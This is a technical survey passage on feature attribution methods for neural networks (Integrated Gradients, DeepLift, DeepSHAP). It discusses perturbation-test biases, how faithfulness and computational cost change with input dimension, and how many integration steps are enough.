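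**Step size.** Removing features in groups takes fewer model evaluations but loses detail. If we remove the four features of the linear example in pairs, the areas become 0.40 and 0.60, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.20. Swapping the top two features no longer changes the result. Large steps therefore favour methods that find the right region but order the features within it badly. With thousands of features, large steps are hard to avoid.

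The stopping point also matters. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one by one from an image of a handwritten zero. Removing them in the order ranked by occlusion changed the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, and after that the order from Integrated Gradients did. A test that stopped at 10 pixels would therefore have ranked the two methods differently from one that stopped at 100.

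When the model is very confident, ordering the first few features correctly has little effect on the area if the test measures probabilities instead of logits. If the outputs 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 are the logits of a two-class model, the probabilities are about 1.00, 1.00, 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50, so removing the most important feature first barely changes the probability. After rescaling, the two areas are 0.72 and 0.87, and the gap between them is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for logits.

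A feature can also affect a class's logit and its probability in opposite directions. If a model's only classes are "cat" and "dog", a feature that adds 1 to the "cat" logit and 3 to the "dog" logit lowers the probability of "cat". Removing the feature raises that probability, so a test on probabilities counts a correct logit attribution as an error. The test therefore favours whichever method explained the output it measures. The simplest fair choice is to explain and test the same output, then repeat both steps with the other one.

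**Normalisation.** Dividing each curve by the total change $f(x) - f(x')$ prevents inputs with large changes from dominating the average. However, inputs with tiny changes can then dominate instead, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies small errors. Researchers can exclude inputs below a minimum change, provided they set the threshold before seeing the results and report how many inputs they excluded.

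Rescaling the attributions by a positive factor has no effect on ranked removal, but it can greatly reduce a method's infidelity. In the earlier table, halving the doubled scores would reduce their infidelity from 7.5 to 0. Rescaling therefore favours methods whose attributions have the right proportions but the wrong total, such as Integrated Gradients with too few steps or a DeepLift implementation that lacks a rule for some layer.

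### Slopes, contributions and the directed prediction change

Removing features in ranked order favours attribution methods that return contributions over those that return slopes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of someone's capital, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, after investing \$100,000 in the first product and \$1,000 in the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, correctly rank the second product higher because an extra dollar would earn more there, while the contributions, \$105,000 and \$10,000, correctly rank the first higher because it supplies most of the capital. Removing the first investment lowers the forecast more, so the test rewards the ranking by contribution.

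Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, studied this bias in detail. They call slope-like scores "local" and contribution-like scores "baseline-oriented". Their starting point is the ordinary prediction change, the difference that each removal makes to the output:

$$\mathrm{PC}_t = f(x_t) - f(x_{t-1})$$

They proved that a method is optimal under this measure if its scores satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ and its ranking stays the same all along the removal path. Under these conditions, each score equals the fall in output from removing that feature, so removing features in order of score produces the largest available fall at every step. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP meet the conditions on linear models, so no other ranking can beat them there. The theorem doesn't extend to nonlinear networks in general, so they relied on experiments for those.

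The study used two datasets: 8,290 credit records with 20 features each, and 77,227 images of skin lesions. It trained a linear model and a deep network on each, and ran seven attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad (the variance of gradients over noisy copies), guided backpropagation and LIME, which fits a small linear model around the input. Random scores served as a control, along with edge detectors for the images. Across all settings, the study evaluated 4,744 configurations. It computed attributions for the logits but measured the effects of removal on the probabilities.

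On all four models, the baseline-oriented methods scored higher than the rest on ordinary prediction change. The plain gradient did only slightly better than random scores, even on the linear models, where it gives the exact slopes. One reason is that the test replaced features of the standardised data with their means, which can move the output in either direction. If a feature has a positive slope and lies below its mean, replacing it raises the output, which lowers the gradient's score.

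They confirmed the bias by changing only the `multiply_by_inputs` setting. When Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP returned multipliers instead of contributions, their ordinary prediction change became consistently worse. A comparison that uses different settings for two methods may therefore measure little more than the effect of the settings.

Their **directed prediction change** corrects for direction. If step $t$ replaces feature $i$, with score $a_i$, we can write it as

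$$\mathrm{DPC}_t = \mathrm{sign}(a_i) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(x_i - x_i') \cdot \mathrm{PC}_t$$

With these signs, the value is negative whenever the output moves in the direction the slope predicts. As with the ordinary measure, the final score compares the two removal orders and gives more weight to early steps. Under the directed measure, the versions of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication scored higher than the normal versions on the deep networks, though the effect was weaker on images. On the linear credit model, the gradient now did much better than the other methods, and DeepSHAP often did worse than random.

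The correction accounts for direction but not size. In the investment example, both slopes are positive and both amounts are above the baseline of zero, so the directed and ordinary measures are identical and still favour the contributions. Ranking by signed slope can also fail to credit correct slopes. With slopes of 5, 0.1 and −5, and all features one unit above their baselines, it gives directed changes of −5, −0.1 and −5, and the opposite order gives the same sequence. Ranking by absolute value solves this.

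The researchers' main practical argument for the new directed measure is that it takes less computation. It uses 20 steps in each order, or 40 model evaluations per input, with no random sampling. For infidelity with small random noise, they used 640 evaluations per image, because the uncertainty with fewer samples made it difficult to tell the methods apart. On one GPU, the directed measure was about ten times faster in the median. The same 40 evaluations also give ordinary prediction change, so a tester can report both measures without further model evaluations.

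It is less clear whether the directed measure can replace infidelity. A good method should score high on the directed measure and low on infidelity, so the two should be negatively correlated. Without LIME, the rank correlations on the four models were between −0.42 and −0.71, which is moderate agreement. Among LIME's settings, they ranged from −0.83 to +0.70. The researchers attribute the exceptions to outliers and to infidelity scores that were nearly all the same, and conclude that the problem was with infidelity. They may be right, but the experiment had no known correct answers to check this against.

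They acknowledge that the measure is less accurate for images, where each of the 20 steps replaces thousands of values and summarises their directions in a single sign. About 4,530 of the 4,744 configurations are settings of LIME, while only 32 are settings of Integrated Gradients and 96 of DeepSHAP. Single-baseline DeepLift was not included. Ordinary prediction change is the appropriate measure for contributions from the three methods compared here. The directed version is useful mainly for testing the methods' multipliers as descriptions of local behaviour.

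## How faithfulness changes with the number of input features

The same perturbation test usually gives different scores on inputs with 20 features and inputs with 50,000. The attributions may get worse as the number of features, $d$, grows. The test may also become coarser or noisier, so that equally good attributions get different scores. Most published results don't separate these two effects, and many also use a different network at each $d$.

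### How the test changes

Iselborn and colleagues removed features in 20 steps for both tables and images. That way, each step would remove one feature from a table with 20 features, but about 2,509 pixels from a 224 by 224 image (50,176 pixels). The order of pixels within a step does not affect the result, so ranking the most important pixel 2,500th instead of first would make no difference.

Removing features in large steps can hide differences between rankings. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, of which 10 contribute 1 each to an output of 10 and the rest contribute nothing. If the tester removes the features one at a time, a perfect ranking gives a most-relevant-first area of 0.005, while a ranking that puts the relevant features in places 41 to 50 gives 0.045. If the tester removes them in 20 steps of 50, both rankings give 0.025.

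Raw areas also change with $d$ when the ranking stays perfect. A perfect ranking gives an area of 0.25 when the model has 10 irrelevant features and 0.005 when it has 990. The extra irrelevant features account for the entire drop, though it looks like a large improvement. A random ranking averages 0.5 in both cases.

A fixed removal percentage has a similar effect. Removing the top 10% of 20 features takes out two, so even a perfect ranking lowers the output by only a fifth. With 1,000 features, the top 10% is 100 features, which can include all ten relevant ones, so the output can fall to zero. Random removal of 10% lowers the output by a tenth on average in both cases. If the number of removed features is fixed instead, the random result depends on $d$. Ten random removals include five relevant features on average when $d$ is 20, but only 0.1 when $d$ is 1,000.

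Whether a test should remove a fixed percentage of features depends on what the additional features are. Doubling a photograph's resolution spreads the same object over more pixels, so removing a fixed percentage of them still removes about the same area. But if a hospital adds irrelevant measurements to a patient's record, removing a fixed percentage takes out more and more of the useful ones. Reporting the whole curve avoids having to choose a rule.

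Tests that use random sets of features become noisier as the number of features grows. In the linear example with 1,000 features, about 90% of random sets of ten contain no relevant feature. If a tester draws 100 such sets for a sensitivity-n test, only about ten provide information about the relevant features. More features therefore require more samples, but testers often use fewer because their computing budget is limited. Iselborn and colleagues, for example, measured infidelity with 1,280 random perturbations per input on their 20-feature table but half as many on images.

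Redundancy is a separate problem, because large inputs often contain many features that carry nearly the same information. The saturated two-feature network gets an area of 0.75 for every removal order. With ten such features, the output stays at 1 until the last one is removed, so every order gives 0.95. The test cannot distinguish a good ranking from a bad one in either case, because the area doesn't depend on the order.

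Redundancy affects rankings even without saturation. If a network averages ten copies of a measurement that contributes 1 in total, each copy scores 0.1 and ranks below a single feature that contributes 0.2. This ranking is correct for individual features, but it hides that the measurement as a whole contributes five times as much as the single feature. Removing only some of the copies also creates inputs in which the copies have different values, unlike any in the training data. Scoring and removing correlated features as a group avoids both problems, but the tester then has to decide how to group the features.

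Redundant input features may make importance rankings unstable. In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) trained networks to predict cancer survival from the activity of 2,000 genes. One method they tested was permutation importance, which shuffles one gene at a time across patients and measures how much the predictions worsen. The median overlap between the top 100 genes from retrained networks was only about 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this to correlated genes, since the network can rely on the others when one is shuffled. This is plausible, but even without correlation, a single gene among 2,000 may have too small an effect to measure reliably.

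### How the attributions change

The average score per feature usually shrinks as $d$ grows, so small errors matter more. If the scores of irrelevant features are normally distributed around zero, about 0.27% of them will be more than three standard deviations from zero. That is 0.05 features out of 20, but about 135 pixels out of 50,176. A relevant feature of moderate strength could rank first in the small input and below a hundred irrelevant pixels in the large one.

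These stray scores don't always come from the attribution method. If all of an input's first-layer weights are zero, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and DeepSHAP all give it a score of exactly 0, however large $d$ is. But trained networks rarely ignore an input completely, so a small score may correctly reflect a small effect.

The distance between the input and the baseline also grows with the number of features. If each of $d$ features differs from its baseline by 1, the straight-line distance is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 4.5 for 20 features and 224 for 50,176. With 50 steps of Integrated Gradients, neighbouring points are about 0.09 apart in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The wider spacing is not necessarily a problem, because networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, so their activations need not change more along the path than those of a network with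 fewer inputs. Integrated Gradients needs more steps only if the slope changes more often along the path, and a growing completeness gap is a sign of this.

If more units cross their thresholds over the longer distance from baseline to input, DeepLift's Rescale rule must combine more average slopes, which creates more opportunities for error. DeepSHAP's additional baselines don't necessarily shorten this distance, because with many independent features, nearly all examples are about equally far from one another and a randomly drawn baseline is rarely close to the input.

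### Gradient noise comes partly from depth

Integrated Gradients often produces scattered, noisy maps for images. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) relates this to "shattered" gradients, which fluctuate more sharply from one input to the next as networks get deeper, until they resemble white noise. This effect comes from depth, not the number of input features $d$, but the two are easy to confuse because people tend to use deep networks for images and shallow ones for small tables.

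Saturation adds to the noise. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that the parts of the path where the output hardly changes contribute disproportionately to the scores. This is consistent with completeness, which only requires the contributions from such a stretch to add up to nearly zero. Large positive and negative contributions from different features can cancel, so the completeness gap can't reveal them. This cancellation requires more than one feature, and an image has thousands of pixels.

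Miglani and colleagues proposed a version of Integrated Gradients that mainly uses the unsaturated parts of the path. Their version was more faithful and less sensitive to noise than the standard one on photograph classifiers. DeepLift avoids gradient noise along the path because it uses only the two endpoints.

### When the network learns the noise

A network with many inputs and few training examples can learn to rely on features that have no real connection to the outcome. A faithful attribution gives those features credit, which counts as an error when the attribution is compared with a list of truly relevant features.

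Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, measured how soon this happens. They gave a network 1,000 examples whose features were all random. With 64 features, it could already fit the training labels almost perfectly. The network had two hidden layers of 16 units, and its number of weights was

$$W = 16d + 305$$

This gives 817 weights for 32 features and 1,329 for 64, so the network starts to memorise the examples at about the point where its weights outnumber them. Having more weights than examples makes memorisation much easier but doesn't guarantee it.

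### Adding irrelevant features to a known signal

With simulated data, researchers know which features matter. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes simulations with 12 features of weak, medium and strong effect, repeated 200 times. DeepLift and DeepSHAP attributions, both computed with the RevealCancel rule, correlated very strongly with the true effects, especially for binary and categorical features. All the simulations used 12 features, so they give a baseline for small inputs but don't show how faithfulness changes as features are added.

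In *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, Fluri (2024) increased the number of input features from 20 to 30 and then to 35. The first ten added features were "spurious", meaning that they had no effect on the outcome but could correlate with features that did. The last five were independent of everything else. Fluri tested DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and three other methods, but not DeepSHAP, on networks with three small hidden layers. Each experiment used 1,000 examples, and Fluri repeated it 100 times.

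The main measure was the share of the variation in the true coefficients that the attributions explained, from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well the network predicted new data.

| Data | $d$ | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients | Network's test $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant, weak correlation | 20 | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.500 |
| All relevant, strong correlation | 20 | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.610 |
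| 10 spurious, weak correlation | 30 | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.437 |
| 10 spurious, strong correlation | 30 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.533 |
| 10 spurious and 5 independent, weak correlation | 35 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.423 |

Fluri concludes that correlation seriously harms faithfulness while irrelevant features have little effect. The table supports the claim about correlation better than the one about irrelevant features. For DeepLift, adding ten spurious features lowered the score by 0.053, nearly as much as strong correlation did (0.062). The five independent features lowered it by another 0.029. The network's predictions also got worse as features were added, so part of the decline may come from the network.

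When input features were strongly correlated, the network's predictions improved, but the attributions moved further from the true coefficients. A network can predict well from a feature that is merely correlated with a relevant one, and an attribution that assigns importance to that feature is faithful to such a network.

All the scores are low, probably partly because Fluri added up the signed contributions over all inputs, using a baseline of 1, the mean of each continuous feature. In a linear model, the contributions of inputs above the mean would almost cancel those of inputs below it, whatever the true coefficient.

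Fluri also measured infidelity with small random noise, which moved in the opposite direction, improving between the first and last rows of the table from 0.0040 to 0.0032 for DeepLift and from 0.0035 to 0.0029 for Integrated Gradients. Infidelity under small noise measures how well the scores describe the network near the input, so it need not agree with a comparison against the true coefficients. A sixth dataset had 35 features and strong correlation, but its published coefficient scores are identical to those of the third dataset and contradict the text, so they are best ignored.

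Passemiers and colleagues covered a much wider range, from 2 to 2,048 features, always with 1,000 examples. Two to six features determined the class, and the rest were random decoys. In the RING data, for instance, an example is positive if its two relevant features place it inside a ring. In XOR, it is positive if one relevant feature is above its midpoint and the other below. They tested Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, but not DeepSHAP. They counted how many of the $p$ relevant features ranked in the top $p$, and did not use a perturbation test.

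The table shows the percentages found, averaged over all values of $d$. The last column gives the average for a random ranking, which is well above zero because the smallest datasets contain few or no decoys.

| Dataset | Relevant features | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 2 | 30.3% | 33.3% | 18% |
| XOR | 2 | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18% |
| RING and XOR | 4 | 34.2% | 34.6% | 20% |
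| RING, XOR and a sum | 6 | 53.6% | 53.9% | 25% |

Performance fell steeply as the number of input features grew, which the averages don't show. On RING, the network's predictions approached chance beyond 32 features. On XOR, most methods got much worse from 128 features onwards. Neither attribution method had a consistent advantage, and sampled Shapley values did about as well.

The poor results are probably due more to the network than to the attribution methods, which can't find a signal the network hasn't learned. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified both relevant features in the RING data with 2,048 features, so the data contained enough signal to find them. Passemiers and colleagues also spent up to 12 hours per dataset searching for better network settings, but the resulting networks still scored only about 0.57 on RING and XOR, where 0.5 is chance and 1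 is perfect.

On 11 real datasets, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients were again nearly tied. The largest dataset had 100,000 features and only 800 examples. For that dataset, the researchers trained a random forest on the 50,000 features each method ranked highest, which is a very coarse test because it keeps half of all features. DeepLift scored 0.841 and Integrated Gradients 0.830 on a measure that combines two kinds of predictive accuracy.

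Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, studied networks that combine several kinds of molecular data. In the 2025 preprint, they added increasing numbers of noise features, trained ten networks at each level, and compared how SHAP values ranked the original features with and without the noise. The agreement fell steadily as the number of noise features increased. Because each noise level required new networks, the networks may have used the original features differently, the SHAP approximation may have become worse, or both.

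### More than half a million genetic variants

Reynolds and Pan (2025) tested attributions on a far larger scale in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*. They trained networks to predict height from about 553,000 genetic variants, with data from roughly 300,000 people. A variant is a position in the genome where people differ, and each person carries zero, one or two copies of its rarer form. The study covered DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and the plain gradient, but not DeepSHAP.

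Reynolds and Pan planted 400 artificial variants in the data so that the correct answers would be known. Of these, 100 had an effect that grew with each copy (additive), 100 needed only one copy to have an effect (dominant), 100 needed two (recessive), and 100 had an effect only in pairs. The table shows the share of each type that appeared among the top 1% of variants.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | In pairs |
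|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| DeepLift | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| DeepLift with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

A random ranking would find 1% of each type, so without smoothing, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on recessive variants. The top 1% contains 5,530 variants, almost 14 times the number planted, so this was not a strict test. When Reynolds and Pan widened the cutoff to the top 10%, both methods found 44% of the recessive variants, compared with 10% for a random ranking.

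They conclude that smoothing helps because it reduces noise in the gradients, but the choice of baseline could also explain the improvement. Their baseline sets each variant to its most common value, and DeepLift and Integrated Gradients multiply by the difference between the input and that value. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant, so everyone else's score for it was exactly 0, which lowered the average used for ranking. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by this difference. SmoothGrad adds noise that moves the inputs away from the baseline, so the gradient affects the scores again. Part of the plain gradient's lead may therefore come from measuring slopes instead of contributions, rather than from the number of features. Running Integrated Gradients without the multiplication would test this.

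In a second test, Reynolds and Pan made decoys by shuffling each block of real variants between people, which broke any connection with height. They trained a new network on the real variants and decoys together, then used the number of decoys in the top 1% to estimate how many of the real variants there were false positives. The estimated share of real variants that were true positives was 77% for DeepLift and Integrated Gradients, 85% for both with smoothing, and 92% for the plain gradient. The decoys doubled the number of inputs to about 1.17 million, but Reynolds and Pan did not use this to compare faithfulness at the two sizes.

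They varied the depth of the network while keeping $d$ fixed. For DeepLift and Integrated Gradients, a variant's score typically varied across retrained networks by about a third of its average with two hidden layers, about 46% with three, and 42% to 44% with four. This suggests that greater depth alone can make scores less stable, though the effect does not grow steadily with each added layer.

In the preprint *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues compared two large input sizes, 26,000 gene-activity values and 350,000 genetic variants. Of the three methods in this report, they tested only DeepLift. They simulated outcomes that depended on 20, 100 or 500 of the input features, with 1,000 or 5,000 examples, and checked how many of those features each method found. They also used each method to select 100 features from real medical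 data and measured how well a model could predict from them.

The main threshold was the top 2%, which is a fair reference because a random ranking finds on average 2% of the relevant features at either size. However, the top 2% contains 520 genes or 7,000 variants. With 20 relevant features, a method can therefore rank the relevant variants far less precisely than the relevant genes and still find them all. Gene activity is also continuous while variants are counts, so a difference in faithfulness between the two datasets can't be attributed to $d$ alone.

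Methods built to select features during training did best overall. Meng and colleagues recommend attribution methods mainly for examining a finished model, and less for choosing which features to use.

### An experiment that would isolate dimension

A better experiment would keep the signal fixed at, say, ten features and add irrelevant ones to bring $d$ to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. It would need two sets of networks.

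Researchers can use **padded networks** to measure how the number of input features affects the perturbation test. They train one network on the ten signal features, then add inputs whose weights are all zero. These inputs don't change the network's output, and all three methods score them 0 and leave the original features' scores unchanged. Any change in the perturbation results must therefore come from the test.

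Experiments with **retrained networks** measure how $d$ affects both the network and the attributions. The researcher trains new networks at each $d$, using more examples as $d$ grows, so that they all predict new data equally well. Training about ten networks at each $d$ would show how much the results vary by chance. Equally accurate networks may still rely on the noise features to different extents, so the researcher should also shuffle all the noise features between inputs and record how much the output changes. Large scores for noise features are probably attribution errors if the output hardly changes, but they are partly justified if it changes a lot.

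At every $d$, all three methods should explain the same output with the same baselines, and Integrated Gradients should use enough steps to keep the completeness gap below a fixed share of the change in output. The tester should include several random rankings and run the removal test twice, once with a fixed number of features per step and once with a fixed percentage. The areas can then be put on a common scale:

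$$S = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $A$ is the most-relevant-first area for a method, $A_{\text{random}}$ is the average area for random rankings, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest area that any ranking can achieve. A random ranking scores 0 on average and the best one scores 1. In the padded networks, the ten signal features have only 1,024 subsets, so trying them all gives the best removal order and the exact Shapley values for a single baseline. For the retrained networks, this soon becomes impossible as features are added, so the best ranking found by any method has to be used as an approximation of the true best.

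Another version of the experiment could replace the noise features with noisy copies of the signal features, to measure the effect of redundancy separately. Changing the network's depth belongs in a separate experiment.

No published study appears to have measured how faithfulness changes with the number of input features for all three methods. Passemiers and colleagues came closest by adding noise to a fixed signal, but their networks' accuracy collapsed as the number of features grew, and they left out DeepSHAP. Zuo and colleagues tested all three methods but kept the number of genes at 2,000, and judged the results by medical relevance and stability instead of a perturbation test. There is therefore no good evidence yet that any of the three methods stays faithful longer than the others as features are added.

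## What each method costs as features, inputs, steps and baselines increase

The amount of computation each method needs is much easier to predict than its faithfulness. All three methods get their scores by running the network forwards and then backwards, so we can estimate the computation mostly by counting these runs. A pass is one forward run on one input followed by one backward run.

Integrated Gradients needs $m$ passes for each of the $n$ inputs, one per step. DeepLift compares each input with one baseline, and DeepSHAP compares it with $K$. The last column uses 10,000 inputs, 50 steps and 100 baselines.

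| Method | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | $n$ input-baseline pairs | 10,000 pairs |
| Integrated Gradients, one baseline | $n \times m$ passes | 500,000 passes |
| DeepSHAP | $n \times K$ pairs | 1,000,000 pairs |
| Integrated Gradients, $K$ baselines | $n \times m \times K$ passes | 50,000,000 passes |

For DeepLift and DeepSHAP, Captum sends the input and a baseline through the network together, so each pair takes about as much arithmetic as two passes. In the example, DeepLift therefore needs about 1/25 of the computation of Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and one baseline, while DeepSHAP with 100 baselines needs about four times as much as Integrated Gradients. With 25 baselines, DeepSHAP would need about the same amount as Integrated Gradients with one. If both methods use the same 100 baselines, Integrated Gradients needs about 25 times as much computation as DeepSHAP.

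The baselines' activations are the same for every input, so a library could reduce computation by calculating them once, storing them, and then running only the backward pass for each input-baseline pair. This would take more memory.

### Memory and batching

A GPU works fastest on large batches, so libraries try to send many steps or baselines through the network at once. Memory use then grows with the number of steps for Integrated Gradients and with the number of baselines for DeepSHAP. Layer outputs take up more of this memory than the copies of the input. A 224 by 224 colour photograph takes up 0.6 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so 50 copies take up 30 megabytes. The first layer of VGG19, an older image classifier, outputs 64 numbers per pixel, and storing these for 50 copies takes about 640 megabytes. The backward run needs the stored values of many such layers.

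Splitting the batch into smaller chunks solves the memory problem without changing the scores, apart from rounding. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that this allows any number of steps in theory. Their 2,990-step run of Integrated Gradients on one photograph with VGG19 took 41.6 seconds on one GPU and 15.1 seconds on eight. At the single-GPU rate, 50 steps would take about 0.7 seconds. Eight GPUs were only 2.8 times faster than one, so a runtime is hard to interpret without knowing the hardware and batch size.

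Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives DeepSHAP's number of passes as steps times examples, but DeepSHAP has no steps. The entry should be baselines times examples, as the matrix's memory column implies. Anyone who uses the printed formula to estimate compute with 50 steps and 100 baselines will get half the real number of example-baseline pairs.

### Where the number of features comes in

The number of features, $d$, does not appear in the formulas because one backward run produces the slopes or multipliers of all $d$ features. Feature ablation removes one feature at a time and needs a forward run for each. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, it needs that many forward runs, compared with 50 passes for Integrated Gradients. Estimating Shapley values from ten random orders of the features takes about 1.5 million forward runs.

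Each pass takes more computation as the number of features increases, by an amount that depends on the network. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the computation in a convolutional layer. The attention layers of a transformer compare every position in a text with every other, so the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. In a fully connected network, only the first layer grows. In the network that Passemiers and colleagues used, increasing the number of features 32-fold, from 64 to 2,048, multiplies the number of weights by 25.

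Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) timed twelve attribution methods in *Time to Focus*, using six time-series datasets and one type of convolutional network. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient were among the fast methods on every dataset. Methods that remove features were much slower on the largest dataset, FaceDetection, whose recordings have 62 time steps on 144 channels, or 8,928 values. Explaining one of these recordings took 41 times as long as explaining one from the Anomaly dataset, which has 150 values.

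FaceDetection also took about four times as long as the other five datasets combined. It has 3.9 times as many values per recording as those five put together, so its running time is about what one would expect if removing features one by one took most of the time. Mercier and colleagues did not test DeepLift or DeepSHAP. By the count above, DeepLift should take about twice as long as the plain gradient, plus the time the library spends replacing gradients.

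### How many integration steps

According to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a single Integrated Gradients explanation takes roughly the computation of one gradient multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the steps roughly halves the computation, so it is useful to know how few steps are enough.

The output of network $B$ from the earlier section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) - 1)$, rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the last third of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2). With $m$ steps, the Integrated Gradients attributions therefore sum to 3 times the share of gradient points that fall in that third. The table compares taking the gradient in the middle of each step with taking it at the end.

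| Steps | Total with midpoints | Total with endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

More steps don't always reduce the error. With midpoints, the error here is exactly $1/m$, or zero if $m$ is a multiple of 3, so three steps give the exact total but four do not. A small completeness gap at one value of $m$ can therefore be luck, and it is worth checking a second value because doing so takes little extra computation.

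Textbook error rates are too optimistic for ReLU networks. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints instead of endpoints in a related calculation, because the error then falls as $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$ with no extra computation. That faster rate holds for smooth functions. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, has a similar guarantee, but the proof in *IGU-LoRA* (2026) assumes that the gradient along the path is twice continuously differentiable. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps, and in network $B$ the error falls only as $1/m$ with either rule. Midpoints are still a sensible choice because they need no more computation, but doubling the steps may halve the error rather than quarter it.

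*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the numerical error of the path integral as a whole. Errors in individual scores can still cancel in that total. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Only $x_1$ has a nonzero slope in the first half of the line and only $x_2$ in the second half, so the correct scores are (1/2, 1/2). One endpoint step gives (0, 1) and three give (1/3, 2/3). The gap is zero both times. The way to catch this is to double the steps for a sample of inputs and see whether the scores themselves change.

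Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap on about 40,000 photographs with the image classifier Inception V3. The table gives the average gap as a share of the change in output, for evenly spaced points and for points chosen with their method.

| Steps | Evenly spaced | Chosen points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
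| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

On this network, Integrated Gradients misses Sundararajan and colleagues' 5% target on average, even with 128 evenly spaced steps. A comparison that uses 16 or 32 steps on such a model mostly tests a poor approximation of the method.

Swain and Singhi's points are closer together where the gradient changes quickly. If $g(\alpha)$ is the quantity to integrate, a sum that takes its value at the start of each step has an error of at most roughly

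$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)| \, (\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2$$

so long steps do the most harm where $g'$ is large. For photographs that brighten from black, this is at about a tenth of full brightness, where the network begins to recognise the image. They estimated $g'$ once from 200 photographs with 128 gradients each, or 25,600 gradients, and used the same points for all the others. The paper advertises savings of up to four times, but these come from a variant that starts from a blurred image. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, the chosen points save about half the steps at best, and at 128 steps they make almost no difference.

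Software can also compute the integral exactly for networks made only of piecewise linear parts. According to Swain and Singhi, this takes about 14,000 gradients per image for large models, so it is more useful for checking an approximation than for routine work.

Integrated Gradients can need more steps for language models than for image classifiers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but it was more erratic for Qwen, and the study used 1,000 steps there. At 500 to 1,000 steps, Integrated Gradients with a single baseline takes as much computation as DeepSHAP with 250 to 500 baselines.

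Fewer steps may be enough for a user who needs only a ranking. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used Integrated Gradients to find words that an attacker had altered in news texts. The quality of the ranking hardly changed after 25 steps (0.644 against 0.645, where the maximum is 1), but the detector built on those rankings kept improving. Its score on a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.803 with 10 steps to 0.839 with 100. The right $m$ therefore depends on the final result being measured, which in a comparison of methods is the perturbation score.

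### Spending steps where they are needed

Inputs differ in how many steps they need, so using the same number for all of them wastes computation. A program can instead start with, say, 50 steps, measure the gap, and double the steps only for inputs whose gap is too large. Endpoint and trapezoidal rules suit this best because the 100-step points include the 50-step points, so the program can reuse those gradients. With the midpoint rule, doubling the steps moves every point, but tripling them keeps the old points.

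*XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, shows how much this can save. It compared a prompt with 128 baselines and used 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five:

$$123 \times 512 + 5 \times 2048 = 73{,}216$$

Using 2,048 steps for every baseline would have taken 262,144 gradients, and the uneven allocation used 27.9% of that. This percentage is not a measured speedup. It leaves out the earlier runs and diagnostic checks, and the study never ran the uniform version to compare its accuracy.

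Most other new variants aim for cleaner maps rather than less computation. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to keep the path close to realistic inputs and away from noisy gradients. They build on Guided Integrated Gradients, which chooses its path step by step, changing the features with the smallest gradients first. Adding steps seems to improve that method's accuracy only slightly. In Swain and Singhi's experiment, its gap was 78.6% with 16 steps and 61.2% with 128, possibly because the path itself changes with the number of steps.

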